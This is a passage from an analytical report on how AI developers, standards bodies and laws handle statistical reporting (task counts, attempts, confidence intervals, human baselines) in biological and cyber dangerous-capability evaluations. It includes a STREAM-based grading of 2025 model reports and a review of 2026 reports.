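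The draft covers only automated benchmarks, so it does not help much with human uplift studies such as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a separate draft for those studies, released on 24 November 2026 with comments open until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence. The NIST centre behind both drafts is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

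In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on NIST's draft. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The document is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests, and is not binding on them or on developers.

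The network covers more of the statistics than most other guidance does. It recommends that evaluators:

- use a power analysis, where possible, to decide how many tasks they need
- make several attempts at each task, and document how many
- report uncertainty, for example as a standard error, a confidence interval or a credible interval
- document how they combined the attempts, for example as pass@k or a mean success rate
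- check an automated grader against human judgments on a representative sample
- use human baselines that are themselves "statistically robust"

Most of these recommendations would improve a dangerous-capability report. But evaluators could follow all of them and still publish an interval that covers only the variation between runs, because the network does not ask them to state which source of variation an interval covers. It notes that more diverse tasks make a shared quirk less likely to affect the results, but does not explain how to correct for tasks that resemble one another. It also does not define "robust" for human baselines, which could mean 12 people or 200.

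The advice on elicitation makes scores from small tests less precise. Evaluators who try many prompts may settle on one that happens to suit those questions, which inflates the score. The network therefore suggests using two to five tasks for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the reported result. STREAM's invented test has 48 questions, so at most 14 would be left for the final score. With ten attempts at each question and evenly spread success rates, the margin of error would grow from about 9 points to about 17.

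The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and acknowledges that the absolute number of tasks matters more. For a small test used to rule out a capability, it may be better to tune and test on the same questions and state this in the report. Overfitting would tend to overstate the model's capability, which is the safer error in this case. This reasoning does not apply when a developer wants to show how much a new model has improved, because overfitting could exaggerate the improvement.

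Companies that host a model may run it with faulty software or reduced numerical precision, which can lower its scores without any visible error. The network also advises evaluators to compare some early results with published ones and investigate large discrepancies. It recommends reading transcripts too, particularly of failed attempts, because these may reveal refusals or misunderstood instructions. These checks are especially important for negative results, so an evaluator who reports that a model failed every attempt could add a sentence on what they found.

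The document does not cover red-teaming or uplift studies, which developers also rely on. Many of its practices suit AI agents, but it refers evaluators elsewhere for problems specific to agents. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so it does not explain how to get from a percentage to a conclusion about a capability threshold.

### Eighty-three out of a hundred

Members of the same network are publishing a series of posts on evaluation practice. The post from France's institute covers what evaluators should prioritise, Singapore's covers tests of more complex systems built on language models, and the one from the EU AI Office's safety unit covers the opportunities and risks to test for. Canada's post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, covers reporting. It was published by ISED, the country's industry department, and is for evaluators of every kind, including developers,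 government agencies and independent researchers. Its proposals come with no means of enforcement.

The post's five minimum disclosures are the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpretation (including statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest. Beyond these, ISED proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals". In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The post does not name the method used to calculate the interval, but the figures match a Wilson interval.

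The Canadian institute wants the interval to cover the choice of questions, which STREAM's sample interval seems to leave out. But the post slightly misdescribes the interval as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the test with other questions. A repeat score would fall inside the interval only about five times in six, because the second set of questions is also subject to chance. A range that contained 95% of repeat scores would be about 1.4 times as wide.

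ISED also compares scores of 83 and 87 out of 100, and warns that the second model may not really be better. This is correct even in the case most favourable to the second model, where it correctly answers every question the first model did and four more. If two equally capable models disagreed on four questions, one of them would still get all four right one time in eight.

The post distinguishes between a single attempt and hundreds of attempts to get a harmful answer, and says evaluators should explain which situation a test represents. But it does not explicitly recommend reporting the number of tasks or attempts. A developer could follow its advice by reporting "83% (95% interval 74% to 89%)" and describing the questions in general terms. A reader could estimate that there were about 100 questions by assuming a Wilson interval and one attempt per question, but the developer should report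 the number.

ISED distinguishes three audiences for disclosure. The public should get enough information to understand the results, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more sensitive material, and developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it. Evaluators who withhold a hazardous dataset should still explain how they built and validated it.

A new US benchmark shows that developers can publish basic statistics while keeping the questions secret. FedScoop reports that DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the NIST centre, keeps its data private so that models cannot learn the questions in training. Scale has disclosed that the benchmark has 600 questions and that the best models score about 67%. If each model made one attempt per question and the questions are independent, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

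### How AI companies would divide up the information

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group for leading developers, offers its own recommendations on biological evaluations. They reflect preliminary thinking among its member companies and are "general rather than absolute", so no member breaks a rule by ignoring them. The Forum sorts information into three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees it | Main contents |
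|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general method, participants' backgrounds, models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, general account of elicitation |
| 3 | The developer and others responsible for safeguards | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

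For the public tier, the Forum wants reports to explain how evaluators calculated the results, in enough detail for readers to assess them critically. Reports of studies with human participants should also give the participants' scores and their expertise in biology. Evaluators should list any concern about statistical power among the limitations. But the brief does not recommend reporting the number of tasks, attempts or participants, or a confidence interval, so a report could mention "limited statistical power" without giving readers any way to tell how limited it was.

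The brief and STREAM differ most on elicitation. Under STREAM, a model report should include the developer's elicitation methods unless an independent party attests to them. The Forum puts such details in the second tier, because they might draw attention to ways of misusing a model. It acknowledges that many experts want them published and that it found no consensus. As a compromise, it suggests developers could publish the hours they spent on elicitation or the general approach, such as giving the model tools.

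That compromise would help readers, though less than it first appears. "We spent 300 hours on elicitation" could describe a team that found a much better method in the last hour, or one that spent most of its time fixing software. Reporting the score before and after elicitation would be more informative, because it would show how sensitive the result is to elicitation without revealing how to reproduce the improvement.

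The tiers also depend on the results. The Forum notes that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, because outsiders need to check that claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This makes sense for a single report, but it could mislead readers who combine published results from many models. Detailed results would come mostly from less capable models, so these readers could underestimate both how well models do on a test and how fast they are improving. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing the numbers of tasks and attempts whatever the result.

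### RAND's suggestions and the evaluators' own standard

*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (Paskov et al., 2025), from the research organisation RAND, covers benchmarks and human uplift studies for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It is meant for developers of powerful general-purpose models, outside evaluators, policymakers and academics. Its suggestions cover the design, implementation, execution and documentation of an evaluation, and draw on fields such as statistics, psychology, economics and biology.

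The RAND document offers suggestions, which are useful for reporting mainly because they connect three general aims with particular stages of the work. The aims are internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is true of the test itself and does not come from a faulty method. It has external validity if it also holds outside the test, and it is reproducible if others can obtain it again. The EU has since required the same three qualities of companies that sign its code of practice. The international network refers evaluators to the RAND document for the design of uplift studies, which its own guidance excludes.

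Outside evaluators have also written a standard for themselves. Members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that includes SecureBio, developed AEF-1 to set conditions for independent assessments. The standard is voluntary, but evaluators can publicly commit to following it. SecureBio describes how it meets AEF-1 under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

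Inadequate access to a model is a common reason for doubting a low score, so SecureBio asks for a version close to the one the developer will release and another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which version it used for each evaluation and how long it had access. If the access was too limited for a proper assessment, it says so in its public report. SecureBio sometimes accepts payment to cover its costs, but never payment that depends on the results, and it discloses whether it was paid.

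SecureBio promises to report its methods and results in "sufficient detail" for readers to interpret its findings, including the evaluations it ran, the software, tools and settings it used, and the scores. The list does not mention the number of tasks, the number of attempts, error bars or the size of a human comparison group. "Sufficient detail" might cover these, but evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether it does.

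SecureBio keeps some tasks private and withholds solutions and scoring information from developers even for the tasks it runs on their behalf. It publishes corrections to its reports when it finds a mistake or changes its mind, and it promises to keep a dated record of changes to its policies. Corrections are especially useful for dangerous-capability results because an error may be found only after a developer has used the result to justify a release. For example, a correction to the number of valid attempts would let readers recalculate the result's uncertainty interval.

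AEF-1 and STREAM complement each other. An assessment could meet all of AEF-1's conditions for independence and access but report only a percentage as its result, and a developer's own report could get full marks under STREAM even if nobody outside the company had access to the model.

### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This category is meant for the most capable models. Companies that breach this duty can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

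The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. The code's Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to write a Safety and Security Model Report for each general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. They must give the report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, by the time they release the model in the EU. A short delay is allowed if they supply an interim version.

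For each evaluation relevant to a systemic risk, the full Model Report includes:

- the results, the tests and tasks involved, and how the company ran and scored them
- how the company elicited the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with human baselines, where there are any, and with other versions of the model and other test settings
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs

The company must also justify its decision to release the model and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The second requirement resembles STREAM's criterion about evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Signatories must also allow a safety margin for the limitations and uncertainties of their assessment when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

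As the network notes, Appendix 3 of the chapter requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It does not specify how many tasks to use, how often to attempt them or which interval to calculate. The code is more precise about time, and gives at least 20 business days as an example of what an evaluation team may need. The list of contents for the Model Report does not include the number of tasks, number of attempts, confidence interval or size of the human sample. A company would probably include some of these when describing how it ran and scored a test, but the wording does not guarantee it.

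The random samples are the code's most original contribution because they let the regulator examine evidence that the company did not hand-pick. But five is very few. If refusals or crashes had spoiled 45% of the model's attempts, five random samples would still miss all the spoiled ones about one time in twenty. To be 95% sure that no more than 5% of attempts were spoiled, the AI Office would need to see 59 random samples, all of them clean. The code commits signatories to provide a sufficiently large number of samples, but only if the AI Office asks.

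The public sees much less than the regulator. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and signatories can remove sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken their protections if published. An independent statistician could therefore be unable to check a score that the regulator can examine in full.

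### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and puts more weight on publication. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and has extra requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these larger companies releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

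A developer can put this information in its model report, so the law does not require a separate document. The law also does not define what a summary of results must contain, and it does not specify a number of tasks or attempts, a measure of uncertainty or a human baseline. A company could write, "We tested the model on virology troubleshooting, and it performed below our level of concern." That sentence arguably summarises both an assessment and its result, however many questions the test had.

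Other provisions of the law could still improve statistical reporting. Large developers must publish a safety framework and explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. They can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow their own framework. If a company promised in its framework to report confidence intervals according to NIST's guidance, that voluntary guidance would become enforceable against it, which also gives companies a reason to keep such promises vague.

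SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. "The model scored 40%, below our threshold of 60%" could be true of a test with only ten tasks, and anyone trying to show that it was misleading would first have to find out how small the test was. A company that redacts its report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These redaction duties do not cover a number that the company never included.

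New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. This would have implicitly covered the numbers of tasks and attempts, since nobody can repeat a test without them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature, and the amended law largely follows California's wording instead. Its penalties are higher for repeat violations, at up to $3 million.

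The three sets of duties divide information between regulators and the public in different ways:

| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies that sign; the AI Act binds the others too | Developers of the largest models, with more duties for those earning over $500 million | Similar companies, from January 2027 |
| What the authority receives | The full Model Report | Summaries of risk assessments for models used inside the company; reports of serious incidents | Similar summaries and incident reports |
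| What the public receives | A summary, where necessary | A transparency report with summaries of assessments and results | A similar transparency report |
| Statistical details named for the report | None | None | None |

In California, material for the regulator goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York it goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Neither office routinely receives the full evaluation results for every released model. Readers are more certain to get some information under California's rules, while the EU's rules give the regulator more information.

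### Should a rule name the statistics?

Legislators have good reasons to write duties in general terms. Evaluation methods change faster than laws. Rules based on the state of the art in 2021 might have covered short programming problems attempted once each, and would make little sense for an AI agent that works on a simulated network for hours. Statisticians also disagree about methods, as Bowyer and colleagues do with Miller about intervals for small tests. A law that prescribed either approach could force some developers to use a worse one.

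Detailed rules also encourage people to satisfy only the wording. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. If a law required at least 100 tasks, for example, a developer could comply by writing ten problems and producing ten variations of each. Qiu found that such a test is much less precise than one with 100 problems from different templates.

Another concern is that companies will publish less if every extra result brings more obligations. This concern is serious for voluntary guidance, which developers can ignore if they find it burdensome, but weaker for SB 53, which already requires a summary of results.

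If a rule is worded generally, nobody can check whether a developer has complied. When the rule is to test with "rigour", a company that ran ten questions once can claim to have followed it, and so can one that ran 500 questions ten times. A regulator who disagrees has to argue about what rigour means before discussing the result. Competitors don't know what it means either, and a careful company that publishes wide but accurate uncertainty intervals may look less sure of its model's safety than one that publishes none.

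The arguments for general wording mainly concern how developers should run and analyse their tests. As with STREAM, they are much weaker against requiring developers to disclose what they did, because every test has some number of tasks and attempts, and every interval comes from some method. A rule requiring developers to state these would not favour any statistical school or set a minimum they could game. If it also covered how many tasks came from the same template, it would have exposed the ten recycled problems.

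In some cases, regulators could introduce a standard list of statistical questions for each evaluation without new legislation. The AI Office can request further information from companies, and the list would fit the code's existing requirement that companies describe how they ran and scored their tests. In California, developers could add the same list to their own frameworks. The answers might take half a page per evaluation.

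### Statistical details in each document

In the table below, "required" means a document makes a detail a condition of compliance or full marks, even if following the document is voluntary. "Recommended" covers weaker requests, including those a developer can decline with a reason. "Absent" means the document does not name the detail, although a general request for rigour or sufficient information might cover it. The interval method is how the developer calculated its error bar, and the human sample size is the number of people in a human baseline.

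None of the documents requires or recommends that developers report or correct for correlation between tasks, so a developer could follow all of them and still treat 40 questions about ten protocols as 40 independent results.

| Document | Number of tasks | Attempts or runs | Uncertainty | Interval method | Correlation between tasks | Human sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Absent | Recommended, as an example | Recommended | Recommended | Absent | Absent |
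| NeurIPS checklist since 2024 | Absent | Absent | Recommended | Recommended | Absent | Absent |
| STREAM | Required | Required | Required | Recommended if unusual | Absent | Required if there is a human baseline |
| BetterBench | Absent | Recommended | Required, unless the test is deterministic | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| International network's practices, building on NIST AI 800-2 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Absent | Absent | Absent |
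| Canadian post (ISED) | Absent | Absent | Recommended | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Frontier Model Forum, public tier | Absent | Absent | Absent | Recommended, as part of the analysis | Absent | Absent |
| SecureBio's practices under AEF-1 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| EU code, Model Report | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| California SB 53 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
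| New York RAISE Act | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

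## Three developers' 2025 reports compared with STREAM

STREAM requires more statistical details than any of the other standards, guidance or laws, so it is a demanding test of what developers publish. In October 2025, Reed and colleagues used it to grade three model reports: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these reports between April and June, before STREAM appeared in August. The grades therefore provide a baseline for later reports, but cannot show whether any developer has adopted STREAM.

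### Choosing and grading the reports

Reed and colleagues limited the study to three reports, one per company. Each company had to have voluntarily committed to testing its models for chemical and biological risks. Each report had to be public, cover a model that was among the most advanced at its release, and contain enough relevant information to grade. Some companies did not qualify because they had published no report for their leading model, or too little about these tests. The three reports therefore come from relatively open companies, and the average score across all developers would probably have been lower.

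Like STREAM's first version, the study covers only benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimates that benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. The grades therefore cover most of Google DeepMind's evaluations but less than half of Anthropic's. They leave out Anthropic's controlled trial of how much AI helps people plan and acquire biological weapons, which McCaslin and colleagues mention as potentially valuable evidence.

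Two of the three researchers separately graded most of the benchmarks, recording a short reason for each grade and the text, table or figure that supported it. All three then discussed the grades. They had less time for the Gemini report, so only one researcher graded it before the discussion.

Reed and colleagues then sent each company's safety team the grades for its own report, with the reasons for them, and considered any objections before settling the final grades. The companies could then point out passages that the graders had missed. The paper does not report whether any company objected or whether any grade changed. Reed and colleagues published their detailed reasons in a spreadsheet alongside the paper.

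### Sixteen criteria out of 23

For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one benchmark in at least one report earned half a point or more. For eight of those 16, at least one benchmark earned the full point. No report earned any points on the other seven criteria.

Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives (three for each kind of grader, three for tests with a human baseline and two for tests without one). The total of 23 appears to count each set of alternatives once. The number that applies to a single benchmark depends on its type:

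| Type of test | With a human baseline | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, with one kind of grader | 28 − 3 − 2 = 23 | 28 − 3 − 3 = 22 |
| Multiple-choice | 28 − 6 − 2 = 20 | 28 − 6 − 3 = 19 |

Reed and colleagues give these results for individual benchmarks. The first, third and fourth rows are the best results in each report:

| Report | Benchmark | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
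| o3 | ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 (for Claude Opus 4) | Parts of LAB-Bench (biology research tasks) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A virology test and a test of weapons-related knowledge | 5 of 19 each |

Two of the printed denominators look wrong. OpenAI had turned ProtocolQA into an open-ended test, which should have 22 or 23 applicable criteria, not 20. LAB-Bench is normally multiple-choice, so it should have 19 or 20, not 23. Reed and colleagues may have swapped the two figures, which is plausible because the paper also misnumbers some criteria. If so, o3's best benchmark met 48% of its criteria and Claude Opus 4's met 55%, rather than the printed 55% and 48%. The figures are therefore too uncertain to rank the two reports.

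The counts also overstate how complete the reports were, because they treat half points and full points alike. A report that at least partly met 11 criteria could have earned anywhere from 5.5 to 11 points. Even a hypothetical report that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would earn only 12 of 23 points, from eight full points and eight half points. None of the three reports comes close to meeting every applicable criterion, which is STREAM's condition for independent scrutiny.

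Reed and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same figures. If one company has published a detail, its competitors can probably publish it too. Some improvements would only require copying a fact from the benchmark's paper, such as the number of questions or the experts' scores. The first example suggests that some reports omitted even the number of questions.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counts 16 pages on the most serious risks in OpenAI's joint report for o3 and o4-mini. Despite this length, the report includes the benchmark that met only 8 of 22 criteria. The Institute also notes that Google had announced a separate, more detailed technical report for each family of models. Those reports could not have raised Gemini's grades, because STREAM counts only what is in the document being assessed. Google's low grades may therefore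 partly reflect how it divides information between documents.

### What no report included

Reed and colleagues name three of the seven criteria that no report met. The first is a sample question with an answer. Anthropic's report describes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, including "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". A reader can work out from the number of questions that a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 points, assuming one attempt at each. But the reader can't tell whether the questions ask for simple facts or for a plan, which matters more for judging the threat. Publishing one redacted question would make this much clearer.

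The reports also lacked full details of elicitation, though they gave some basic information. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", but without those details readers can't judge how far the model's real ability might exceed that bound.

The third missing item was a concrete account of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but did not explain how the results would combine. If a model crossed the thresholds on three of six benchmarks, for instance, a reader would not know whether Anthropic should raise its risk estimate. OpenAI's policy is to set "indicative thresholds" in advance, and Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish such indicators before testing. They accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole,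 so they would let the developer revise its interpretation later.

This omission made it hard to check the conclusion in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* that o3 does not reach the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI for stating that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, without explaining how it reached this view or what results would change it. That criticism matches the grade Reed and colleagues gave using a formal checklist.

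### Error bars in one report, experts in the other two

All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which SecureBio asks models to solve problems in laboratory procedures. The companies disclosed different facts about it:

| Detail | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled confidence intervals | No | No | Yes |
| Human experts' scores | Yes | Yes | No |
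| Answer format | One correct answer | Every correct answer | One correct answer |

The Gemini report therefore showed how uncertain the score was, but not how it compared with a virologist's. The other two reports gave the comparison but not the uncertainty. Reed and colleagues do not discuss whether Gemini's intervals accounted for the choice of questions or only for variation between runs, and STREAM does not require developers to state this.

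SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the final version of its virology test, which has 322 questions. TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and virologists with doctorates scored 22.1%. If each model attempted each question once and the questions are independent, each model's score has a margin of error of about 5 points.

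Both models score so far above the experts' average that a reader could manage without those margins, provided the experts' average is itself fairly precise. But the gap between the two models is 6.2 points, with a margin of about 7.6, so the scores alone do not show that o3 is better. A paired comparison might settle the question, but it cannot be done from the average scores.

Gemini's results are much harder to interpret without expert scores. Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the new model did somewhat better on every test. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications to all six results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three. The original chart showed that Google's models were improving, but not that this one had reached roughly expert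 level on the tests.

The added virology comparison is unfair to the experts, because they had to find every correct answer while Gemini had to find only one. But Gemini scored 37.6% in the harder format, well above the experts' 22.1%, so the conclusion holds. SecureBio gave each virologist only questions that matched their declared expertise, whereas the models were tested on the whole set. This probably favoured the experts, which makes the models' lead more convincing.

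SecureBio published the experts' scores in April 2025, two months before Google's report came out. Google could have included them with a sentence about the difference in format.

### A tie that an error bar would have confirmed

OpenAI used a single-answer format for the virology test, in which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. In SecureBio's harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who relied on the equal scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology troubleshooting.

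Reporting confidence intervals would not have prevented this, because an ordinary interval doesn't show how the models would do in a harder format. If OpenAI's version had about 322 questions, each score of 59% would have a margin of error of about 5 points. With 10,000 questions, the margin would fall to about 1 point, and the tie would look conclusive.

The formats probably give different results because a model can succeed in the easier one by recognising one correct statement, while in the harder one it has to judge every statement correctly. Suppose each question has five statements and the model's judgments of them are independent. A model that judges 85% of statements correctly would get all five right 44% of the time (0.85⁵), and one that judges 81% correctly would do so 35% of the time. With these invented accuracies, which reproduce SecureBio's two scores, a 4-point difference on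 single statements becomes a 9-point difference on whole questions.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. That is plausible even at 59%, because a test's scores can level off well below 100% if its answer key contains errors or some of its questions are ambiguous.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap in the harder format. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the 9-point difference has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, and pairing the results by question would probably narrow it. But the two comparisons differed in more than format. OpenAI used an early version of the test with a slightly different set of questions, and SecureBio ran the later tests itself. To measure the effect of format alone, one evaluator would have to give both models the same questions in both formats,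 with the same prompts and computing limits.

OpenAI disclosed the format it used. STREAM asks developers to note departures from a test's recommended method, but SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have noted this departure. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI explained clearly that it had replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. OpenAI appears to have adopted the harder format later, since its subsequent report, *GPT-Rosalind 5.5*, has a section called "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting".

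A developer can guard against this problem by reporting results in more than one format, or by explaining which format it chose and whether a better model could still score higher. The explanation can be a single sentence: "Models chose one answer from a list, so this test may not detect improvements that would appear if they had to identify every correct answer."

### How reliable the grades are

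All three graders helped write STREAM, so they understood well what each criterion was meant to cover, but outsiders using only the published wording might not reach the same grades. Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgments. They do not report how often the two analysts' first grades matched, which would show how much the results depend on who grades.

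Some findings would hold even if a few grades changed. Gemini's best benchmarks met six fewer criteria than the best benchmark in either of the other reports, a gap probably too large to be explained by disagreements over wording. This finding would be more certain if two people had graded Gemini's report from the start, because a second reader might have found something the first missed. The finding that seven criteria went unmet in every report is more fragile, since a half point for any benchmark on one of them would reduce the number to six.

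The best result in each report also depends on how many benchmarks the report contains, because a developer that describes six has more chances of a high count than one that describes three. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a study of what documents disclose about whether models have seen test material in training, avoids this problem because its two coders examined only the first capability score in the body of each document.

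That study covered 41 documents, including 12 system cards, and reports some of the coders' disagreements. The coders agreed on whether to include 38 of the 41 documents (93%). But nearly all of the documents belonged in the analysis, so the coders would often have agreed by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, works out to only about 0.63. Reed and colleagues could calculate alpha for most of their grades from the analysts' original notes.

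No outside group appears to have regraded the three reports with STREAM, and none of the companies appears to have published a reply. *Benchmark Contamination* is the later study with the most similar design, but it addresses a different question, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the grades.

The three reports were chosen deliberately, so their average cannot represent the industry, even with a confidence interval. Reed and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise with newer models. They have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time, but their data cannot confirm this because they graded only one report from each company.

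## Sample sizes, attempts and error bars in developers' current reports

OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra contains many of the details that the 2025 reports lacked. OpenAI gives the number of tasks for most of its biological and cyber tests, and the number of experts behind three of its human baselines. But in its written descriptions, it gives the number of attempts for only two of the cyber tests and none of the biological ones, and it gives no confidence intervals for either kind of test.

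Anthropic publishes a system card for each model and summarises the cards on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). The summary of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, condenses the *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) for that model and Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model with stronger safeguards. The summary includes very little information about the size of the tests.

In this table, "not in text" means the developer does not give the detail in its written description. A chart or, in Anthropic's case, the full system card may still include it.

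| Test and location | Tasks | Attempts at each | Result | Uncertainty | Human comparison | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ProtocolQA (section 10.1.1.1.2) | 108 questions | Not in text | 41.36% | Not in text | 19 scientists with doctorates | 54% |
| OpenAI: TroubleshootingBench (10.1.1.1.4) | 156 questions about 52 protocols | Not in text | 48.44% | Not in text | 12 experts with doctorates | 36.4% |
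| OpenAI: SRE-Bench (10.1.2.3) | 262 files from 19 programs | 4 | 99.2% at pass@4 | Not in text | Not in text | Not in text |
| OpenAI: Sandbox Bench (10.1.2.4) | 22 targets | Not in text | 10 solved | Not in text | Not in text | Not in text |
| Anthropic: ranking protein designs (Mythos 5.1 summary) | Not in text | Not in text | 49.3% | Not in text | Not in text | Not in text |
| Anthropic: ExploitGym (Mythos 5.1 summary) | Not in text | Not in text | Number of working exploits, in a chart | Not in text | Not in text | Not in text |

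Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as ahead of Mythos 5, at 49.3% to 48.2%, but does not explain what the percentages measure. If they are the share of problems each model got right, and the two results are independent, the test would need about 16,000 problems for the 1.1-point lead to exceed its margin of error. Partial credit would reduce the number of problems needed, but a reader can't tell by how much.

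Anthropic does not report the number of tasks in ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that the benchmark has 869 challenges, though Anthropic may have used a different version. Anthropic does disclose that an AI judge decides whether each exploit used the intended flaw, and that this judge is always the model under test. A gap between two Claude models' scores could therefore come partly from one model judging more strictly than the other.

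### A score just below the threshold

In ProtocolQA, a model must fix a serious error in a published laboratory procedure. It is one of four tests that OpenAI uses for its "High" biological threshold, which concerns help for novices with known threats. Astra scored below the limit only on this test. The ProtocolQA limit of 54% is the 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists, each with more than a year of laboratory experience.

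If Astra made one attempt at each of the 108 questions, and the questions are independent, the Wilson 95% interval around its score of 41.36% is about 33% to 51%, entirely below the threshold. But OpenAI also reports a more cautious score of 45.37%, which counts every refusal as a success. The interval around that score is 36% to 55%, which doesn't quite rule out performance at the experts' level.

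The number of attempts could change this conclusion. A score of 41.36% on 108 questions equals 44.67 correct answers, so Astra probably did not make a single attempt at each question with right-or-wrong marking. Three attempts at each would fit, because 134 successes out of 324 is 41.36%, but partial marks could also explain the fraction. With three attempts and evenly spread success rates, the interval around the cautious score would end at about 52%, just below the threshold. OpenAI could easily have reported the number of attempts with the score, but readers have to guess it.

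The threshold is uncertain too. With 19 people, a 95% interval for the true 80th percentile runs from the eighth-best score in the group to the best. OpenAI does not give the individual scores in its text, so readers can't work out how wide that range is. The near miss did not affect the decision, because Astra crossed the thresholds on the other three tests and OpenAI treated it as High.

### Refusals that change the answer

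On another of the four tests, the result depends on how the developer counts refusals. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in publications. OpenAI set the threshold at 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers. Astra scored 63.33% (38 correct answers). When OpenAI also counted refusals and evasive answers as successes, the score rose to 90% (54 answers), so Astra must have refused or evaded 16 questions.

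If OpenAI had excluded those 16 questions, as SecureBio does in its tests, Astra would have scored 86% on the remaining 44, with a Wilson interval of 73% to 94%. That score is above the threshold, but the interval includes it. Of the other two scoring rules, one puts the model below the threshold and the other puts it above. OpenAI bases its decision on the highest figure, which is the safest choice when the purpose is to rule out a capability. The rule that produces this figure also implies that Astra refused about 15% of the questions on TroubleshootingBench. The share would be about a quarter only if OpenAI had excluded refusals from the adjusted score.

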